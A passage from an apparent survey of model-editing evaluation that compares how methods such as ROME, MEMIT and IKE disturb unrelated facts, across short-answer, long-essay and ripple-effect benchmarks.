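| 150,000 | 23.8 | 89.2 | 0.127 | 86.5 |
| 15,000 | 23.4 | 87.7 | 0.431 | 76.8 |
| 1,500 | 23.1 | 87.2 | 0.539 | 74.3 |
| 150 | 23.0 | 87.1 | 0.552 | 74.1 |

The older metric, the old-against-new score, stayed between 87.1 and 89.7, while top-1 overlap fell from 95.4 to 74.1. At the usual setting of 15,000, the older metric showed a locality loss of only 1.6 points, even though the model's most likely next token had changed on nearly a quarter of the questions.

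Liu and colleagues describe the older scores as only weakly correlated with the strength of the penalty. They measure this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two orderings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Between the old and new scores on CounterFact, τ is 0.87, which isn't weak. The old score puts the six models in nearly the right order, and its main fault is that the differences between them are too small to notice.

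Token match on zsRE deserves harsher criticism than they give it. They report a τ of 0.60 but ignore its sign, which is wrong because the score rose as the damage increased. It was 38.5 for the unedited model and 43.4 at λ = 15,000, where top-1 overlap had dropped to 43.6. The edits probably taught the model to reply in zsRE's short style, which gained more matching tokens than the damage lost. A single accuracy figure hides this effect, but separate counts of the answers gained and lost would show it.

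### Do the scores rank methods consistently?

An editing method that is more local than another should usually rank higher on both CounterFact and zsRE. Liu and colleagues ranked ten methods on each dataset, using Llama 3 8B, and computed the rank correlation τ between the two rankings. With the older scores, τ averaged 0.10, so a method's rank on one dataset barely predicted its rank on the other. With the newer scores, it averaged 0.82. On GPT-2 XL, the averages were 0.11 with the older scores and 0.62 with the newer ones.

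The 0.10 somewhat overstates the problem. It is the average of 0.28 for exact match and −0.09 for a comparison between two different scores. One score compares the old and new objects on CounterFact. The other is token match on zsRE, where the edits aren't counterfactual and have no such pair of objects. Two different scores could disagree even if each were sound. Still, 0.28 is far below the 0.75 to 0.97 that the newer scores reached.

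Different measures can rank editing methods inconsistently and hide real differences between them. AlphaEdit, a relative of MEMIT that constrains the weight change differently, nearly matched MEMIT on old against new (87.2 against 87.7), but its KL divergence was higher (0.63 against 0.43). On zsRE, AlphaEdit scored higher than MEMIT on token match (45.3 against 43.3) but lower on top-1 overlap (32.6 against 46.0).

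A locality score means little without the edit success rate, because an editor that did nothing would score 100. WISE, which keeps edits in a separate memory, had a top-1 overlap of 97.7 on CounterFact, but only 18% of its edits succeeded.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their scores. They read only the model's prediction for the next token after the question, so they miss changes that appear later in a long answer. The strength of the penalty is also only a proxy for locality and doesn't fully determine it. In addition, top-1 overlap can fall when only the wording changes, as when an answer that used to begin with "Illinois" now begins with "He works at the Illinois". So the fall to 74.1 accurately measures changed behaviour but isn't a count of changed facts. It also followed 2,000 simultaneous edits, so it doesn't show how far a single edit spreads.

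### Mentioning the edit first

The wording of the question matters as much as the score. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to move the Louvre to Rome in a small version of GPT-2. After the edit, merely mentioning the Louvre made the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome" and raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican". The researchers call such edits "loud facts". A question about Obama that didn't mention the Louvre would not have exposed the problem.

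Their benchmark, CounterFact+, therefore puts the edited statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt. Where CounterFact has "The native language of Montesquieu is", CounterFact+ has "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The right answer is still French. They made one edit at a time and used the old-against-new score. These are the results for GPT-J:

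| | Plain prompt | Edited statement first |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 83% | 63% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |

The row for the unedited model is needed as a baseline because that model loses 20 points with no edit, perhaps because language models tend to repeat words they have just read. The damage due to an edit is the gap between the edited and unedited models on the same prompts. For ROME that gap grows from 4 points to 30, and for MEMIT from 1 to 23. On GPT-2 XL, the model edited with ROME fell from 76% to 14%, while the unedited model fell from 78% to 52%.

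MEMIT is best on plain prompts, while constrained fine-tuning is best on the longer ones. However, fine-tuning's edits often fail when the prompt is reworded, so its lead on longer prompts doesn't make it the better editor.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues proposed KL divergence as a locality score three years before Liu and colleagues used it as a baseline. The score compares the edited and unedited models on the same prompt, so the unedited model serves as the control. When the edited statement was placed before the prompt, the divergence rose about fivefold for ROME on GPT-J and elevenfold for MEMIT, but only 1.6-fold for constrained fine-tuning. The absolute values, around 0.00001, are far smaller than the 0.4 or so in Liu and colleagues' tests. The published formula is a plain sum, but the reported values may be averages over a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, so only the ratios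 are safe to use.

The longer prompt is a fair test because it resembles ordinary use. A text about one French-speaking actress may well go on to mention other French speakers. A test that never mentions the edited subject leaves out the situation in which spread is most likely.

### Letting the model finish its answer

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much teacher forcing inflates the scores of editing methods. Their best-known result concerns edit success rather than locality. Methods that scored about 96% in the usual tests averaged 38.5% when the edited model, Llama 2 7B, had to answer real quiz and search questions unaided.

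To find the cause, they changed one part of the test at a time on 3,000 questions, using Llama 3 8B. With a short instruction in the prompt, ROME's success rate was 93.0% under teacher forcing and 85.1% when the model wrote its own tokens. The second figure fell to 78.3% when another language model, a stricter judge, scored the answers. All three tests cut the output off at the length of the reference answer. When the model could write until it stopped naturally, the rate was 55.6%, so the cut-off had hidden more errors than teacher forcing had. For example, one edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the physics Nobel Prize, but then kept repeating his name.

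The same change of method usually lowers locality scores too, though by less. These are scores after a single edit, on CounterFact's locality questions:

| | Teacher forcing and cut-off | Free answer and judge |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, Llama 3 8B | 93.1% | 84.5% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3 8B | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| Fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| MEND, Llama 2 7B | 58.1% | 64.9% |

MEND's score went up, so the usual method doesn't always overstate an editor's performance. These comparisons also change the prompt, the cut-off and the judge at the same time, so they can't show how much of the difference is due to teacher forcing.

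Yang and colleagues conclude that a single edit generally has little effect on a model's other abilities. Results on their own benchmark fit this conclusion: with free answers, ROME scored 92.0% on locality and MEMIT scored 88.1%. But they drew the locality questions at random from zsRE, and questions so distant from the edited fact are unlikely to show much of an edit's spread. After 1,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B, both methods scored 0% on the same questions, again with free answers.

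### Testing without a list of questions

All these tests depend on somebody having written the right questions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, tried to avoid this by generating inputs that are not sentences at all. They took 2,000 CounterFact prompts and, before the first layer, added random noise to the token vectors of the subject, the relation or the whole prompt, making three noisy versions of each. They fed each version to the model before and after editing and compared the vectors h and h′ that resulted at the last token:

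embedding stability = h·h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which equals 1 if they point the same way. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, it was 0.84 for MEMIT and 0.52 for ROME. Text stability is the same measure on ordinary prompts that are related to the edited fact but have no single right answer. MEMIT scored 0.71 on it and ROME scored 0.51.

The method produces unlimited test inputs without human labels, but it is unclear what they test. A noisy vector has no known right answer, so nobody can say whether the model's output for it should have changed. The noisy inputs also start from the edited prompt. If the noise is small, the model may still treat the input as the edited question, and the score then counts the intended change as damage.

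Embedding stability does not always separate methods better than CounterFact does. On Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 77.2 on CounterFact's usual measure and MEMIT scored 70.1, but their embedding stability was almost the same. The results don't show whether the neighbourhood prompts exaggerate AlphaEdit's advantage or the noisy inputs miss it. Embedding stability is useful for detecting that something has moved, but it can't identify a changed fact.

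### The same edit, harmless or damaging

The choice of protected facts can reverse a verdict. *When Successful Knowledge Graph Edits Displace Correct Answers* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) demonstrates this most clearly, though it studies knowledge-graph embedding models, not language models. A knowledge-graph embedding model has one vector for each entity and answers a question by ranking all the entities as candidates.

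Suppose the model ranks "chemist" too low among Marie Curie's occupations, and an edit changes the vector for "chemist" to raise its rank. If "physicist" was in tenth place, it may drop out of the top ten, although its own score hasn't changed. The vector for "chemist" is also used for every other question about occupations, so correct answers about Einstein can drop out in the same way.

Lai and colleagues counted an edit as damaging if it pushed any protected answer out of the top ten. They applied this rule to 300 edits of one model, with different sets of protected facts:

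| Protected facts | Edits causing damage |
|---|---|
| Other facts with the edited entity as their answer | 0 |
| Other correct answers to the same question | 243 |
| Correct answers to the same question about anyone | 262 |

A researcher who checked only the facts that use the edited vector as their answer would have called all 300 edits perfectly local. The pattern reversed, to 25, 14 and 11, with a different editing method that lowered the competing answers by changing the vector of the person in the question. Lai and colleagues advise choosing the protected facts before evaluating an editor, based on what its users will need. This advice also applies to language models, although the numbers don't, because language models don't keep one vector per entity in this way.

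### What a sound test needs

The case of Jeanne Moreau's teacher showed that a fair test needs protected facts that the model answered correctly before the edit. On zsRE, this requirement would leave only about 660 of Liu and colleagues' 2,000 questions. It also biases the sample towards facts that the model recalls reliably, so the test may underestimate the spread to facts it recalls less reliably.

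The unedited model must also answer the same prompts as the edited one, including any added context. A second control helps test whether an edit spreads to related people in particular. If a model makes errors about an actress's teacher after an edit to her birthplace, the experimenter should check whether it also makes them after an edit to a stranger's birthplace. If it does, the cause is general damage rather than the connection between the actress and her teacher.

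When answers are sampled at random, each prompt needs several samples. Suppose an unedited model calls a man French in 90% of samples and Belgian in the other 10%. Two samples from the same model will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so an experimenter who took one sample before a harmless edit and one after it would report a violation that often. Always taking the most probable token removes this randomness, but then a tiny shift in probabilities can change the answer when two tokens are nearly tied. The choice of edits also adds uncertainty. With 2,000 CounterFact records, Meng and colleagues gave a 95% margin of about 1.1 points on the old-against-new score for GPT-J, so the half-point gap between AlphaEdit and MEMIT is weak evidence of a real difference.

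Finally, the facts tested for unwanted changes must be closely related to the edited fact. Meng and colleagues warned in 2022 that zsRE's randomly chosen questions are not a sensitive measure of damage, and their results for GPT-2 XL support this. Plain fine-tuning lowered the score on zsRE's locality questions only from 24.2% to 23.2%, but lowered the score on CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts from 78.1% to 40.4%.

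CounterFact's neighbours may share only the old object with the edited subject. After an edit to Jeanne Moreau's birthplace, the neighbourhood prompts would be about other people born in Paris. CounterFact does not select prompts about people connected to her, such as her teacher, so Rosati and colleagues instead had edited models write whole passages about related people.

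## A study of long texts in which teachers, bands and relatives changed

When Rosati and colleagues published their study in June 2024, nearly all tests of edited models covered only the next few words after a prompt. People often use language models to write whole paragraphs, so the researchers had each edited model write two short essays in separate runs, one about the subject of the edit and one about a related entity. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the related entity is the Champ de Mars, the Paris park beside the tower.

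The study found related entities automatically in Wikidata. For each edit, a query collected every item that links to both the subject and the old object, then kept the item with the most such links. For Ramon Magsaysay, a president of the Philippines, the result was his son, Ramon Magsaysay Jr. The prompt asks for an essay about the son that covers details such as his father, citizenship and occupation, but it doesn't give the answers, so the model has to supply them itself. The dataset has 3,867 of these pairs based on CounterFact and 3,522 based on zsRE.

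This design tests the entity that an edit is most likely to disturb, so the results probably overstate the effect on an average entity related to the subject. The chosen entity also shares the old object with the subject, so some of its facts may rightly change.

The main experiment covered GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 2 7B and its chat version. Rosati and colleagues edited each model with constrained fine-tuning, MEND, ROME, MEMIT and IKE, one edit at a time. They drew 100 edits from CounterFact and 100 items from zsRE, using each zsRE item twice, once to insert a false fact and once to insert a true one. This gave 300 edits and 600 essays for each combination of model and method.

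### Nine statements and a trained rater

Raters rated their agreement with nine statements about each pair of essays from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements cover whether the essays reflect the new fact, keep the old facts, contradict themselves or each other, stay on topic and read naturally. The most important statement for locality is that most of the old facts are still true in the essay about the related entity, ignoring the new fact. The old facts come from Wikidata, not from what the model wrote before the edit.

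Eight graduate students in computer science rated a small set of essays. Some were by the unedited Llama 2 chat model, some were by the model after a ROME edit, and some were written by the researchers as if the edit were true. The students agreed poorly. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.34 overall, even after the researchers had replaced the worst surveys. It was 0.55 for whether the essays reflected the new fact, 0.21 for whether they kept the old facts, and about zero for whether they contradicted themselves.

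The students rated the ROME essays below the unedited ones on most questions, and the human essays highest. The human essays show that a text can adopt a false fact and still keep most of the old facts. But they are not a fair benchmark for recall, because the human writers could see the correct answers.

The students produced 648 ratings, too few to train an automatic rater, so Rosati and colleagues had GPT-4 produce another 7,164. They trained DeBERTa, a smaller language model, on GPT-4's ratings, and its agreement with the students was 0.45. The version used for the published scores also trained on the students' ratings, so its higher agreement of 0.62 is not an independent check.

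Factual drift is the rise, after an edit, in the share of previously true statements that the essays contradict. To measure it, four of the researchers compared essays with statements such as "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889" and marked whether each essay supported the statement, contradicted it or did neither. This task was simpler than the students' task, and the researchers agreed much better (α of about 0.65). A second DeBERTa model learned to reproduce their labels with 85% accuracy. Factual drift was higher for ROME and MEMIT than for the other methods, which is the main reason to trust the direction of the ratings despite the students' disagreements.

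### How much the related essays lost

These are the average ratings for keeping the old facts in the essay about the related entity:

| | Llama 2 chat | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| MEMIT | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| ROME | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| MEND | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| IKE | 4.9 | 4.1 |

Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.4, so an average over 300 edits has a standard error of about 0.14. The drops of 0.8 to 1.0 points on Llama 2 chat are much larger than that, but the drop of 0.1 for MEMIT on GPT-J could easily be due to chance.

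The averages also combine very different kinds of edit. On Llama 2 chat, the false edits from CounterFact lowered the rating from 5.8 to 3.9 with both ROME and MEMIT, which is more than twice the drop in the table. The false edits from zsRE lowered it from 4.1 to 3.2 with ROME and 3.3 with MEMIT. After the true edits from zsRE, the rating rose slightly, to 4.5 and 4.2.

An edit that accidentally corrects another fact also raises the rating, so the rise doesn't show that true edits leave other facts unchanged. Still, the large losses came from false edits, which matters in practice because people correcting outdated facts intend to make true edits.

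The losses also have to be set against how well each method made its edits. For the CounterFact edits on Llama 2 chat, the results were:

| | New fact appears in the subject's essay | Old facts kept in the related essay | Short-answer locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.2 | 5.8 | |
| MEND | 1.6 | 5.7 | 92% |
| IKE | 2.5 | 5.5 | 52% |
| MEMIT | 5.5 | 3.9 | 96% |
| ROME | 5.6 | 3.9 | 94% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 5.9 | 3.3 | 73% |

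MEND and IKE kept the old facts but barely made the edits. All three methods that did make the edits lost about two points or more. On this evidence alone, the damage could simply be a side effect of any edit that works.

The results for the false edits from zsRE suggest otherwise. IKE got the new fact into the subject's essay about as well as ROME did (5.4 against 5.3), but the rating for the related essays stayed at its unedited level of 4.1 with IKE and fell to 3.2 with ROME. Rosati and colleagues also found no significant correlation between how fully essays adopted the new fact and how well they kept the old ones. GPT-4 with the new fact in its prompt did well on both, scoring 5.2 for the new fact and 6.1 for the related entity's old facts across all the edits, though there was no unedited GPT-4 for comparison. GPT-4 also sometimes refused an edit. When told that the Econlockhatchee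 River flows into the Wadbilliga River, it objected in one essay that the Wadbilliga is in Australia, but accepted the claim in the other.

### Good short answers, worse essays

The last column of that table shows locality scores from a standard short-answer test that Rosati and colleagues ran on the same models. ROME and MEMIT scored between 94% and 99% across all three sets of edits to Llama 2 chat. IKE scored only 52% on the CounterFact edits, although its related essays were nearly as accurate as the unedited model's. The short-answer test would rank MEMIT first and IKE last, which is nearly the reverse of the ranking based on the essays.

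Across individual edits, the ratings for keeping old facts had almost no correlation with any of the short-answer measures (rank correlations between −0.08 and 0.05). Rosati and colleagues suspect that short-answer tests measure little more than which words tend to occur together.

The weak correlation also has more ordinary possible explanations. Raters agreed poorly on this question, and noisy ratings correlate weakly with everything. The tests also measure different things, since the essays are about the entity most closely tied to the edited subject. Finally, an essay about an edited subject's son will usually name the father, and the CounterFact+ results showed that mentioning the edited subject is enough to make an edit spread much further. The model may therefore trigger the damage itself as it writes a long text.

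### The Champ de Mars problem

The guide for raters treats similar sentences in opposite ways, which makes the old-fact ratings hard to interpret. Suppose an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, and the model then writes that the Champ de Mars is a park in Rome near the tower. For the statement about the new fact, the guide says this sentence deserves "strongly agree". For the statement about old facts, it gives a sentence placing the Champ de Mars in Rome as an example of "strongly disagree", because the park used to be in Paris.

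The same sentence therefore earns the top mark for adopting the edit and the bottom mark for preserving what was true. An essay that keeps both the park and the tower in Paris gets the reverse. An essay could satisfy both statements, for example by describing a park in Paris without mentioning the tower, but this depends on how the item about the new fact is worded. In the survey itself, the related essay must not contradict the new fact, so leaving the tower out would be acceptable. Under the guide's heading for the same item, the essay must give evidence that the new fact is true, which it can't do without mentioning the tower.

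As with the Space Needle in London, the right answer depends on whether the tower moved or was always in its new city. Neither the ratings nor factual drift distinguishes a necessary change, such as moving the park, from an unnecessary one, such as moving a teacher. Since the Wikidata query deliberately selects entities that share the old object, cases like the Champ de Mars may be fairly common in the study's data, and some unknown part of the two-point loss probably reflects legitimate changes.

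One edit that Rosati and colleagues list as a success shows how much change a reader may tolerate. It changed the philosopher Martin Buber's birthplace to Bangalore. The fine-tuned Llama 2 then wrote that he spoke Kannada at home, took a doctorate at Bangalore University and taught there. The story is consistent, although his schooling doesn't follow from his birthplace.

### The teacher, the band and the married couple

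The best-known examples come from an error analysis of 200 outputs. Rosati and colleagues read the 20 CounterFact outputs with the lowest automatic ratings, roughly the worst fifth, for each method on GPT-J and Llama 2 chat. They sorted the errors into types and picked examples of each type at random. The examples therefore show what kinds of failure occur, but not how often each occurs.

After a MEMIT edit, GPT-J generated an essay that described Jeanne Moreau as a Polish actress born in Warsaw. In a separate essay about her teacher, Denis d'Inès was born in Krakow to a Polish sculptor who moved to France in 1941 and taught at the Sorbonne. The family then emigrated to the United States "when war broke out", although the war had begun two years before the father's supposed move. Rosati and colleagues classified the case as "changed too much".

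Whether this counts as a locality violation depends on what GPT-J had learned about d'Inès, and there are reasons to think it had learned little. Even without an edit, its related essays averaged only 3.8 for agreement with Wikidata, just below the neutral point of the scale. Only 8% of the CounterFact edits replaced a fact that GPT-J had learned. The model also chose its words partly at random, at a temperature of 0.9 (near 1, most of its natural variety remains), so a second run might have produced a different biography of d'Inès. Rosati and colleagues show no unedited essay about him.

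The error matches the edit, and chance is a poor explanation for that. A model inventing a biography for a French actor could choose many birthplaces, and Krakow is an unlikely one unless something has made Poland more probable. The invented sculptor and the muddled dates can be explained without the edit, since GPT-J often makes up details. The case is therefore reasonable evidence that the edit affected what the model wrote about the teacher, but weak evidence that it replaced something the model had known.

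After fine-tuning changed the location of Barren Earth, a Finnish progressive metal band, to Sydney, Llama 2 chat wrote that the band was formed there in 2013 and gave it a new line-up. The essay gives the number of members as five but names only four, all with English-sounding names. These names fit Sydney better than Helsinki, which again suggests that the edit caused the change. Although the essay is about the edited subject, the new line-up also changes which musicians belong to the band. However, a band that had really formed in Sydney would probably have had different members, so this is a less clear violation than the change to the teacher's nationality.

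Llama 2 chat, edited with IKE, wrote essays about the writers Paul Guimard and Benoîte Groult, who were married to each other. In the essay about Guimard, Groult is his cousin and close friend, while in the essay about Groult, the two are married. Rosati and colleagues class this as a contradiction between passages rather than a failure of locality. That is the safer description because the conflict is visible without knowing what the unedited model would have written, although it isn't strictly a logical contradiction, since cousins can marry. Calling it a locality violation would require showing that the unedited model reliably described them as a couple. Nothing about the word "cousin" points to the edit either, so the model could plausibly have made it up for unrelated reasons.

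In another example with the same couple, a MEMIT edit gave Guimard a Russian birthplace, and Llama 2 chat then described him as a cosplayer born in 1985. Its essay about Groult, who was born in 1920, still mentioned Guimard as a friend and fellow feminist. The edit damaged Guimard's biography more than Groult's. Rosati and colleagues interpret the result as the creation of a new person with the same name, while the model still describes the original Guimard when it writes about his wife.

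### Later studies of longer texts

Researchers have since tested edited models on long texts many times, but mostly to see whether the edit itself persists. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) checks whether a model keeps an edited statement through a full biography. *ManiEdit* (2026) scores long answers by how closely they match the target text in wording and meaning. Neither measure would detect a change to someone's teacher. *KLOD* (2026) lets an edited Llama 3 8B write up to 32 tokens freely but reports no locality score for those answers, on the grounds that matching them against reference answers would measure something other than agreement with the unedited model.

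*AlphaEdit* (2024), which introduced the MEMIT relative of the same name, also uses Rosati and colleagues' test. The method scored best on all three reported measures, but the models tested were GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, so the result adds little about newer ones.

Two studies from 2025 address the question more directly. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) examines edits written as free text instead of triples. Earlier work had tested the locality of these edits with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam, on which most edited versions of Llama 3 8B performed much like the original. Differences between the editing methods were much clearer on questions written to test locality, which were scored against the unedited model's answers.

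The other study looks at instructions. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *ScEdit*, asked edited models "how to" questions whose answers depend on a fact. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a traveller from China should book a flight to Rome. A traveller from Korea who wants to see the Louvre should still fly to Paris, and this second kind of question tests locality. The model receives a plan that stops just before the city's name, and it passes if it finds the old city more probable than the new one:

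| | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 85.8% | 92.5% |
| MEMIT | 85.1% | 92.1% |
| ROME | 83.4% | 75.7% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 25.8% | 8.4% |

ROME, which seemed nearly harmless on GPT-J, lowered the newer model's score by 17 points. MEMIT lowered it by almost nothing, but only 59% of its edits carried over to the plans that should have changed, compared with 90% for ROME.

These scores still cover only the next few words. GPT-4 rated the models' complete plans on whether they followed the new fact and were workable, consistent and complete, but none of these ratings covers facts about other entities. The ratings did confirm that short tests miss errors in long answers. When ROME changed the native language of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes from Dutch to English, the edit passed every short test, but the model wrote a plan based on Arabic. The correlation between the short-test score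 for using the new fact and the rating of the full plan was only 0.17. Human raters' agreement on whether a plan contradicted itself was slightly worse than chance, as it had been for the students in 2024.

The strongest recent evidence that edits affect other facts in free text comes from Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They made ten successive ROME edits to Llama 3 8B, then had the edited and unedited models continue thousands of sentence openings from Wikipedia, sorted into 50 groups by topic. For each group, GPT-5 read a sample from both models and, with no protected facts chosen in advance, proposed a description of how the models' texts differed. Another model then used the description to guess which model had written texts that GPT-5 had not seen. A description counted only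 if the guesses were reliably better than chance.

On average, 37 of the 50 descriptions passed. In one group, the unedited model mostly described entertainers as entertainers, with small factual mistakes. The edited model regularly turned them into political figures, often with ties to the Soviet Union or Albania. One of the ten edits had Tirana, the Albanian capital, as its new object. As with the teacher from Krakow, the best reason to think the edit caused the errors is that they match it. These entertainers had no particular connection to the edited subjects, so the errors spread well beyond related people. A conventional test, which compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word on a separate set of statements, showed almost no change in the same edited model.

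The differences are clear across many texts but modest in any one text. Given one text from each model, the guesser would put them in the right order about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Pope and colleagues caution that a description can pass even if parts of it are inaccurate. They didn't repeat the experiment with ten other edits, so it's unclear whether the politics are specific to Tirana or would appear after any ten ROME edits.

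## Changes to other facts about the edited entity

An edit is most likely to affect other facts about the same subject. For example, after an edit changed the band Barren Earth's location to Sydney, the model's output also described a different line-up. The design of locate-then-edit methods puts these facts at risk because the value they replace encodes many facts about the subject.

### Three ways to lose a fact

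Suppose an edit turns the basketball player Grant Hill into a soccer player. The protected fact is that he represents the United States. A model that loses this fact can go wrong in three ways, shown here with invented answers:

| What happens to the old answer | "Which country does Grant Hill represent?" | Accuracy | Old against new |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new object replaces it | "Soccer" | Wrong | Fail |
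| A third answer replaces it | "Canada" | Wrong | Usually a pass |
| It disappears in incoherent text | "Hill Hill the Hill" | Wrong | Usually a pass |

Accuracy does not distinguish between the three. The old-against-new score only measures whether "United States" is still more probable than "soccer", so it usually misses the second and third. It is also a poor test for other attributes because the new object is often the wrong kind of thing, and even a badly damaged model will rarely output a sport when the prompt calls for a country.

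### One other attribute per edit

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, ran an early test of this kind of spread. For 804 CounterFact edits, they picked another Wikidata relation of the same subject at random and had GPT-4 turn it into a question. After an edit to the language of the band La Dispute, for instance, they asked for its genre. These were the scores on GPT-J, where 100 is perfect:

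| Method | Other attributes |
|---|---|
| SERAC | 99.5 |
| T-Patcher (adds a few neurons to the last layer) | 91.5 |
| MEMIT | 86.8 |
| IKE | 84.1 |
| ROME | 78.9 |
| MEND | 73.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 12.9 |

Yao and colleagues' conclusion that editing methods change only the target attribute is overstated for ROME and MEND, which fell more than 20 points short, and wrong for fine-tuning. The questions may also have been easy. One of the three published examples asks for a person's gender, and later work found that edits to other attributes almost never change it.

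### RippleEdits

Two months later, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) introduced a harder test, a benchmark called RippleEdits, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They give its size as 5,000 edits, but their breakdown adds up to 4,000: 2,000 facts recently added or changed in Wikidata, 1,000 random facts, and 1,000 facts about subjects whose Wikipedia pages get many views. The recent edits are true. For the random and popular ones, they replaced the true object with a false one of the same type.

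By "ripple effect" they mean the changes an edit should cause. Four of their six criteria test for such changes, and the last two test locality. Their running example gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

| Criterion | What the test asks for | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's sibling | Prince |
| Compositionality I | The profession of Prince's sibling | Carminowe's profession |
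| Compositionality II | The sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | The sibling of Prince Roger Nelson | Carminowe |
| Preservation | Prince's other siblings | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother | The same as before |

For each of 54 relations, Cohen and colleagues listed the other relations that depend on it. The list for "mother" includes siblings, aunts and uncles. They then built the relation-specificity questions from the subject's other Wikidata facts, leaving out the relations on the list. The edited model could write up to 20 tokens, and its answer counted as right if it contained any accepted name for the correct object.

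They kept only edits that had succeeded and only questions that the unedited model had answered correctly. Every point below 100 on relation specificity therefore represents a fact that the model gave before the edit and no longer gave afterwards. These are the percentages of such facts that survived:

| | Recent | Random | Popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, ROME | 59.3 | 38.9 | 20.6 |
| LLaMA 7B, in-context | 77.9 | 69.6 | 78.0 |
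| GPT-NeoX 20B, ROME | 80.3 | 50.7 | 50.8 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B, in-context | 80.7 | 61.9 | 74.4 |

ROME kept only 22.3% of the facts about popular subjects on GPT-J, the model that Yao and colleagues used, far below its score of 78.9 on their test. The two tests differ in their edits, questions and scoring, so the gap has no single explanation. Some losses may also be legitimate. If a test's list of affected relations leaves out one that the edit makes more or less likely, a reasonable change counts as damage. Such omissions can't easily explain why in-context editing kept nearly four times as many facts about popular subjects as ROME on LLaMA, since both methods faced the same kinds of question.

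Preservation is a weaker test. Its prompts, such as "The award received by X which is not Y is", exclude the new answer, and any one of the original answers counts as correct, so a model that had lost nine of ten awards could still pass. Before filtering, there was only about one such question for every two edits. Every method scored close to 100% on recent and popular facts, but ROME, MEMIT and MEND scored between 10% and 31% on random facts. Cohen and colleagues suggest that models retain knowledge of popular entities more easily. The relation specificity results are evidence against this, since ROME on LLaMA did worst on popular subjects.

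In-context editing did best overall. Cohen and colleagues used a simpler form than IKE, putting a sentence beginning "Imagine that" before the question and giving no worked examples. Averaged over the six criteria, LLaMA scored between 81 and 83 with this prompt and between 49 and 61 with ROME. The one exception was GPT-NeoX on recent facts, where ROME scored 71.4 and in-context editing scored 69.9. Much of in-context editing's advantage came from changes that should follow from the edit, so the average exaggerates its advantage in locality.

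Cohen and colleagues also read 200 failures for each of several combinations of model and method. For LLaMA edited with ROME, the model gave the original object in 20.5% of them, declined to answer (with "unknown" or "a mystery", for example) in 45%, and produced what they call noise in 34.5%. Noise includes both wrong objects and unrelated text, so the category doesn't distinguish between the three outcomes in the Grant Hill example. The percentages also don't describe locality failures alone, because the sample mixes the six criteria and repeating the original object is an error only where the answer should have changed.

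### The same benchmark in 2026

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, ran 100 single edits from the popular set on newer but still small models. Two of the models were masked diffusion models, which start with an answer that is all blanks and fill it in over several steps. Park and Jo adapted MEMIT to these two models. They first fitted the edit only to the all-blank answer, then corrected this by also fitting it to partly filled answers.

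| | Edits that succeeded | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 44% | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MEMIT | 99% | 41% |
| LLaDA 8B (diffusion), adapted MEMIT | 18% | 65% |
| LLaDA 8B, with correction | 58% | 73% |
| Dream 7B (diffusion), adapted MEMIT | 20% | 56% |
| Dream 7B, with correction | 70% | 51% |

Park and Jo warn against ranking the rows, because each covers only successful edits, and one row has only 18. The Qwen result is the most informative because nearly all of MEMIT's edits succeeded. MEMIT also lost about six in ten of the other facts tested. Preservation was 100% in every row, which fits the suspicion that the test is too easy.

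Edit success also matters when interpreting locality results in other studies. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) treats these results as invalid when edit success is low. It also divides locality into keeping the other correct answers and keeping the subject's other attributes.

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, tested 120 popular edits on two older models. On Llama 2 7B, relation specificity was 86% with IKE, 53% with ROME, 41% with MEMIT and 33% with their own method, MEGA. MEGA alters the model's internal vectors while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged, which is evidently not enough to protect a subject's other facts.

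IKE's advantage did not extend to GPT-2 XL, where it scored 39%, almost the same as MEMIT. It wasn't the best overall on Llama 2 either, averaging 38% against 50% for ROME. The average here includes edit success but leaves out logical generalisation and preservation. IKE passed only 5% of the tests that used another name for the subject. Cao and colleagues chose their edits to include enough composition questions, so their averages aren't comparable with those of 2023. Still, the overall lead of in-context editing seems to depend heavily on the prompt and the model.

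### Which biographical facts move

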